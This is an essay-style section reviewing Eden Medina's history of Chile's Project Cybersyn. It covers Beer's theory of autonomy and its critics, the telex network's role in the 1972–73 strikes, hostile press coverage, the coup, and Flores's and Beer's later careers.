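Beer answered the charge of centralisation in a lecture in February 1973. He called the choice between centralisation and decentralisation a myth, because no organism or organisation could survive at either extreme. He cared instead about "effective freedom", the amount of freedom that each part could have without endangering the whole. In Medina's reading, this implies that people can calculate freedom and that it should have a numerical limit (pp. 180–181).

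Suppose, for example, that the mill stops completely, the clothing factories have enough yarn for ten days, and CORFO needs three days to bring in more. The mill can then have a recovery time of 10 − 3 = 7 days. If the recovery time were longer, the clothing factories might have to stop, and if it were shorter, the state would be interfering before it needed to.

The arithmetic depends on agreement about what has to stay stable. Espejo raised this difficulty when he, Flores and Schwember commented on Beer's draft. He wrote that social phenomena went further than control, and that "there is for instance the problem of power". If cybernetics did not account for power, a government might use cybernetics for repression. The three Chileans also suspected that social progress required some instability. Beer replied that he could not "write the next book in this one lecture".

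This was a serious objection, and Beer's reply did not answer it. If the mill stops because its workers are on strike against the interventor, output falls and absence rises, much as they might in an epidemic. The software cannot measure whether the workers are right. After seven days the warning goes to CORFO, whose officials may be the people the workers are striking against. Under a theory that treats stability as the goal, the workers have no standing to say that the arrangement itself should change.

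Project Cyberfolk, Beer's plan for citizens, had a similar limit, since it would have given viewers a new way to answer politicians without letting them choose the subject. In March 1972, Beer proposed putting meters in a representative sample of homes so that people could register pleasure or displeasure while they watched a political speech on television. The government could then respond to discontent quickly instead of repressing it.

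Ian Erik Smith, an anarchist who reviewed the book for *Fifth Estate* in 2015, goes much further than Espejo. He calls Beer's reconciliation of autonomy and stability a "sleight-of-hand trick", in which people may do as they wish as long as the state can easily neutralise what they do. He thinks Medina misses this. The government, he argues, paid lip service to participation while building an industrial system closer to Taylorism and Henry Ford's mass production than to emancipation.

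Smith is right that the freedom Beer allows ends where it threatens the whole. But a mill could reorganise its shifts or change its methods without endangering anyone else's supply, and those decisions matter a great deal to the people who work there. The Chilean state had trouble even getting factories to send their figures, let alone neutralising what they did. Smith also rejects all mass industrial society, capitalist or socialist, so no redesign of Cybersyn could have met his objection.

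The *Radical Philosophy* review, *Transitional programme*, takes nearly the opposite view. It presents Cybersyn as the means to move Chile from private capitalism to a workers' democracy, and accepts Beer's distinction between control and domination. This describes the plans well, especially those of December 1972, but gives them more weight than Medina's findings about the factories support. The review also quotes Beer, who asked how one level of a system could become socialist if the level that contained it, the world economy, remained capitalist. In that case, he thought, capital could still oppress people even if the state owned it in their name.

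### What Medina later took from the case

In the 2015 paper Medina applied the history to "algorithmic regulation", the publisher Tim O'Reilly's term for government that sets a goal, measures results in real time, uses algorithms to adjust its actions and periodically checks that the algorithms work. Jacobin published a popular version, *The Cybersyn Revolution*, the same year. She drew five lessons. The state can push designers to serve people whom the market neglects. Older equipment can still be valuable, as the telex machines were. Systems need privacy protection, which she says begins with asking what data a task requires. The public needs to understand and democratically control the algorithms that affect it, and she finds more promise in Beer's plan for worker-built models because it could have shown workers how the software judged their factory. Finally, governments should consider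 changing their organisations instead of looking for a technological fix. The privacy lesson relies partly on the recovery time, which she describes as protection "engineered into the system's design", although the telexes in her own book show how little it protected. The small number of figures is a better example, but it owed much to the limits of telex and punched cards, and Medina warns that designers can no longer count on such limits. She proposes making algorithms more like law, paying attention to how people develop and adopt them, and having institutions to protect civil rights.

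## What did the system do between the October strike and the coup?

In October 1972, two months before Allende tried the operations room, a national strike led to a use of the telex network that its designers had not planned.

### The October strike

An association of 40,000 independent truck owners began the strike to stop the government from creating a state-owned rival. The association was part of the *gremialista* movement of trade and professional associations, which had started as a protest against nationalisation. According to Medina, shopkeepers, bank clerks, professional bodies and some student and peasant organisations were among those who joined the strike. In her account, the strikers wanted to halt the economy and create the conditions for a coup. The government had to find another way to move food, fuel and raw materials around a country more than 5,000 kilometres long.

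Flores proposed putting the decision makers in one place. He set up a command centre in the presidential palace for about 35 people, including the president, the cabinet, the heads of the coalition parties and representatives of the National Labor Federation. Other centres dealt with transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. Telex machines, many of them already in place for Cybersyn, connected these centres to the palace, and Flores added a secret telephone network of 84 numbers (pp. 148–150). Palace staff turned incoming messages into reports for senior officials, then sent the officials' orders back, bypassing the bureaucracy.

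CORFO's telex room, which normally received production figures, became the command centre for industry. Espejo told Medina that when a factory reported a fuel shortage, staff forwarded the message to enterprises that could help. Sometimes an interventor knew that the raw materials he needed were in Valparaíso but had no truck to fetch them. He asked the CORFO committee for his industry, which could get another enterprise to send one, while other messages showed which roads were open. Espejo thought this would have been harder under normal procedures. Solving the problems he described required a telex machine and someone with the authority to ask for a truck, but not Cyberstride's forecasts.

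Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day, and Flores gave the same figure. Beer called the noise of the 20 machines at CORFO "indescribable." Even if all the messages had gone through those machines, each would have handled only a hundred a day, so the estimate is plausible.

Gustavo Silva, CORFO's executive secretary for energy, credited the network with coordinating 200 trucks that stayed loyal to the government, against 40,000 striking drivers. The 40,000 figure matches the association's membership, so it may not be a count of the trucks off the road. With one loyal truck for every 200 strikers, the government could not waste a journey, but 200 trucks could not have supplied the country, however well officials directed them. Silva also liked having a written record, which telephone calls did not leave, because his staff could use it to find out why something had gone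 wrong.

### How much difference did it make?

Medina argues in chapter 5 that technology can shape political history by making certain actions possible. She says the network helped the government survive and linked Allende's "revolution from above" to the "revolution from below" of workers and grassroots organisations (p. 150).

Most of the evidence for this comes from the later recollections of people who ran the network. A more useful source is a letter of 6 November 1972, in which Herman Schwember told Beer that the growth of the team's influence and power had "exceeded our best imagination". The letter is good evidence that the government valued the team's work, but it does not show how many deliveries depended on that work.

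Workers also did a great deal without the network. They defended factories against paramilitary attacks, and groups from neighbouring plants seized private firms that had stopped production. The historian Peter Winn credits this kind of organisation with holding the strikers to a stalemate. Flores played down the machines, telling Medina to "forget technology" because the network consisted of "normal people". She finds this fair but too simple, since he had arranged people and machines to work together. Allende also made a political concession that the network could not prevent when he brought three senior military officers into his cabinet.

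The claim about linking the two revolutions is weaker. The National Labor Federation had representatives in the palace, but the exchanges Espejo described were between CORFO committees and interventors, whom the government had appointed. In her doctoral dissertation, *The State Machine*, Medina (2005) reports that she went to union meetings and advertised in Chilean periodicals to look for workers who remembered the project. None of the workers she found had heard of Cybersyn or even of a telex network. The evidence shows a link between the government and its own managers much more clearly than one with the grassroots, although workers could have benefited from a fuel delivery without knowing how officials arranged it.

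Medina's more modest claim, that the network made a faster response possible, holds up. Without the telex machines, officials would still have had telephones and loyal drivers, but they would have found it harder to follow hundreds of shortages at once. We can't tell whether the government would have fallen without the network.

### The team divides

The strike changed what Flores and Beer each thought technology could do. Flores still believed Cybersyn was useful, but as minister of the economy he faced inflation, a lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices and hoarding. Prices rose by 183.3 per cent between March 1972 and March 1973. He later told Medina, "The room is not going to stop tanks and planes and bigger strikes." He may have been speaking with hindsight, but his decisions at the time suggest he already thought so. When he became finance minister, he moved Tomás Kohn and another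 factory modeller, Jorge Barrientos, from Cybersyn to his ministry to work on the national finances.

On the day Schwember celebrated the team's influence, Beer telexed Espejo that the whole concept was "two orders of magnitude bigger" than Cybersyn. By December he had drawn a plan for regulating distribution and consumption as well as production. The plan extended from the Chilean people up to the Ministry of Economics, and Cybersyn was only one of its inputs. Around the same time, he also proposed that workers control the system.

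Beer and Flores drifted apart. In February 1973 Beer wrote that their relationship had "almost wholly collapsed". According to Schwember, Flores resented Beer for interfering in his dealings with Allende, while Beer believed he understood Chilean politics better than many of his Chilean colleagues.

In May 1973 Espejo, who now ran the project day to day, wrote to Beer that in the short term "the ideological problems are in a second place". He thought models of real economic problems could help dismantle the bureaucracy. Beer grew frustrated with what he saw as Espejo's technocratic leanings. Many of the engineers who had joined as the team grew also saw their work as technical. Schwember's diagrams of the system put a worker at the centre, but ECOM's diagram for a data-processing conference put a mainframe there, with the caption "Our friend ... the computer!"

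The core team was still interested in theory, and some of its members formed a study group, the Group of 14, which read work on cybernetics and information theory and invited the biologists Maturana and Varela to speak. But Medina observes that the project was separating from its cybernetic and political origins, and that people did not associate the telex network with the rest of Cybersyn (p. 166).

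Beer's larger plan had a practical weakness, because it would have extended to the whole society a system that most factories were not yet using properly. Flores was more realistic about what the government could do in 1973, but he offered little alternative to Beer's plan except harder work on the immediate crises.

### Big Brother and the "bad dream"

Most of the public first heard of Cybersyn in January 1973, when the British newspaper *The Observer* ran the headline "Chile run by computer". Other publications followed:

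| Date in 1973 | Publication | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| 23–30 January | *Ercilla*, a centrist Chilean magazine | "The Big Brother of Mr. Beer" |
| 15 February | *New Scientist*, Britain | "Chile Leaps into Cybernetic Future" |
| 15 March | *Qué Pasa*, a right-wing Chilean magazine | "The UP Controls Us by Computation" |
| April–May | *Science for People*, Britain | "Everything Under Control" |

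Joseph Hanlon in *New Scientist* and John Adams in *Science for People* objected that the system was too centralised and could be used against the Chilean people.

Herb Grosch, an American computing expert at the National Bureau of Standards, did not believe the system existed. In a letter to *New Scientist*, he doubted that Beer's team could build a major new model "in a strange and primitive hardware and software environment" within a few months. He called the idea "beastly" and was glad it was "only a bad dream".

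Beer had already answered similar doubts by saying that the system used simple equipment such as telex machines, drew on good programmers in London and Santiago, and left many tasks to people. He was also tired of hearing that only the United States could build such a thing (p. 178). Medina thinks Grosch's letter reflects an assumption that rich countries pioneer computing and poor ones do not (pp. 186–187). In her dissertation, she notes that Grosch had gone to Santiago in the late 1960s to advise the previous government on computers, so he was not simply ignorant of Chile. He was wrong about the telex network and the temporary version of Cyberstride, which both worked, but he had better grounds for doubting the economic simulator.

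Medina attributes the hostile accounts mainly to the Cold War. Foreign observers saw a Marxist government with a computer and thought of an all-powerful state, and Allende's opponents in Chile had good reason to encourage that association. Harrowell sums this up in a blog review of the book: "Show me your Cybersyn and I'll show you your fears." Medina also draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that inventors need other people to take up their work but lose control of it once others do (p. 177).

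The Cold War explains the tone of *Qué Pasa* better than that of *Science for People*, the magazine of a radical science movement in Britain. *Science for People* was not hostile to socialism, and its criticism seems to have come from a more general distrust of experts and central control. Espejo, Flores and Schwember had raised a similar worry with Beer.

Medina grants that the critics had a point. She writes that it "took little political imagination" to see how the system could serve central control in another setting (pp. 183–184). General Carlos Prats, the head of Chile's armed forces, was interested in military uses for the operations room. Beer's defence, that limits on freedom could protect freedom, did not help. Medina says that people who did not know his work must have thought it sounded like a slogan from George Orwell's *1984* (p. 181).

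Beer also wanted the government to use Cybersyn as propaganda. He seems to have drafted a speech for Allende to welcome visitors to the operations room, which praised "our very own Chilean engineers" and left out the foreigners. Nobody Medina interviewed could remember whether Allende had delivered it. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) argues that the project was "a masterful branding effort" and not a road to socialism. That reasonably describes the operations room, which impressed visitors although economic data never reached it directly. But it does not describe the telex network, which was the most useful part of the project and the part people were least likely to connect with its name.

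### The last months

Many factory managers still gave the project little of their time. Medina concludes that changing their habits was at least as hard as installing the telex network or writing the software (p. 190).

The Yarur cotton mill in Santiago was well placed to take part in the project. It was the country's largest textile mill, with about 3,000 workers, and already had telex equipment and its own computer. The government had also sent some of its best managers there. But Patricio Taulis, the interventor in charge of the mill's finances, told Medina that he had sent the figures to CORFO himself, with at most an assistant's help, and that the government had not made the project a priority. His predecessor, Juan Francisco Sánchez, had moved to CORFO's textile committee. Sánchez liked Beer's ideas, but recalled that "our urgencies were brutal" and that he had no patience for requests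 to send papers. A manager who could not get spare parts already knew why his output was falling, and a statistical warning would not have helped him get them.

In August 1973 the opposition organised a second truck drivers' strike. The government again used the telex network to find trucks, supplies and open roads. Medina wrote in her dissertation that the network was again vital to keeping Allende in power. In Project Cybersyn, she later gave more weight to what it could not do. Opponents attacked the trucks, buses and trains that were still running, and twenty people had died by the middle of the month. More and more factory workers were joining the Movement of the Revolutionary Left (MIR) and preparing to fight. Allende made Flores, who was 30, general secretary of the government, responsible for its communications.

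On 8 September, Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Medina does not know why, but suggests that Allende may have been willing to try anything. The request is hard to reconcile with Flores's recollection that Allende had come to regard the project as marginal. It shows that he had not forgotten the room, though he could have learned little from its slides about a threatened coup.

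The coup came three days later, on 11 September. Air force jets fired rockets at the palace around noon, and by two o'clock Allende was dead. Espejo and the project coordinator, Guillermo Toro, left CORFO with four packages of photocopied documents. Toro later said they had to save the papers "to tell the tale". The military tried several times to understand Cybersyn, then dismantled the operations room.

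### Did geopolitics decide its fate?

Medina concludes that a political setting can rule out a technology "regardless of the merits or shortcomings of the system". The telex network is her best example. It worked, and the government depended on it during two strikes, but it lost its purpose when the government fell. The dictatorship's free-market policies excluded state management of industry and workers' power. Long before the coup, American pressure had also made the project harder by worsening the shortage of foreign currency.

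The team had planned to finish the system by October 1972, but almost a year later it had still not completed the simulator or won over the factory managers. Beer later admitted that the team's model "could not adequately represent" changes in economic management that had nothing to do with legal ownership. Better relations with Washington would have eased the shortages, but they would not have fixed the model or given Espejo authority over factory managers.

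Medina is therefore right that the coup ended Cybersyn in September 1973, but the coup does not explain the project's other troubles, including why so much of it was unfinished. If Allende had served his full term, the telex network and the daily reports that CORFO compiled from it would probably have continued, but the prospects for Beer's full design would still have been poor.

### Flores and Beer change places

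The epilogue describes Flores's imprisonment on Dawson Island, where the dictatorship held him with other members of Allende's government. He explained their defeat to his fellow prisoners in cybernetic terms and convinced Sergio Bitar, the former mining minister. In a history published in 1986, Bitar argued, consistent with Ashby's law, that the government had disrupted the market, which had regulated much of the economy, without developing new controls fast enough to replace it (p. 229).

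Flores became dissatisfied with the explanation. "My problem was not variety," he told Medina. His problem as a minister had been persuading other people. Maturana's work led him to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued that people are thrown into situations where they must act without time to reflect. Flores felt this described his years in the cabinet. He and the computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which argues that computers should help people make requests and commitments to one another, rather than make decisions for them (pp. 230–231).

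He later became a wealthy international consultant and co-wrote a book that praised democracy with a market economy as the best political arrangement so far. Beer moved the other way. Munger's *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer* contrasts the consultant who drove a Rolls-Royce around his country estate with the man who later taught the musician Brian Eno about complex systems in a stone cottage in Wales. In *Beyond Dispute* (1994), Beer proposed "syntegrity", a method of group problem-solving based on the geometry of the icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces. He hoped it could help resolve conflicts in places such as the Middle East.

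Medina writes that by the end of the 1990s Beer and Flores had "switched places" (pp. 232–233). This is true of their wealth and of Flores's politics, but Beer had called for a revolution in government before he heard from Chile. Flores's ideas also changed less than his politics. In October 1972 he had put 35 people in a palace and connected them to others who could get things done, and as a consultant he was still teaching organisations how to turn conversations into action.
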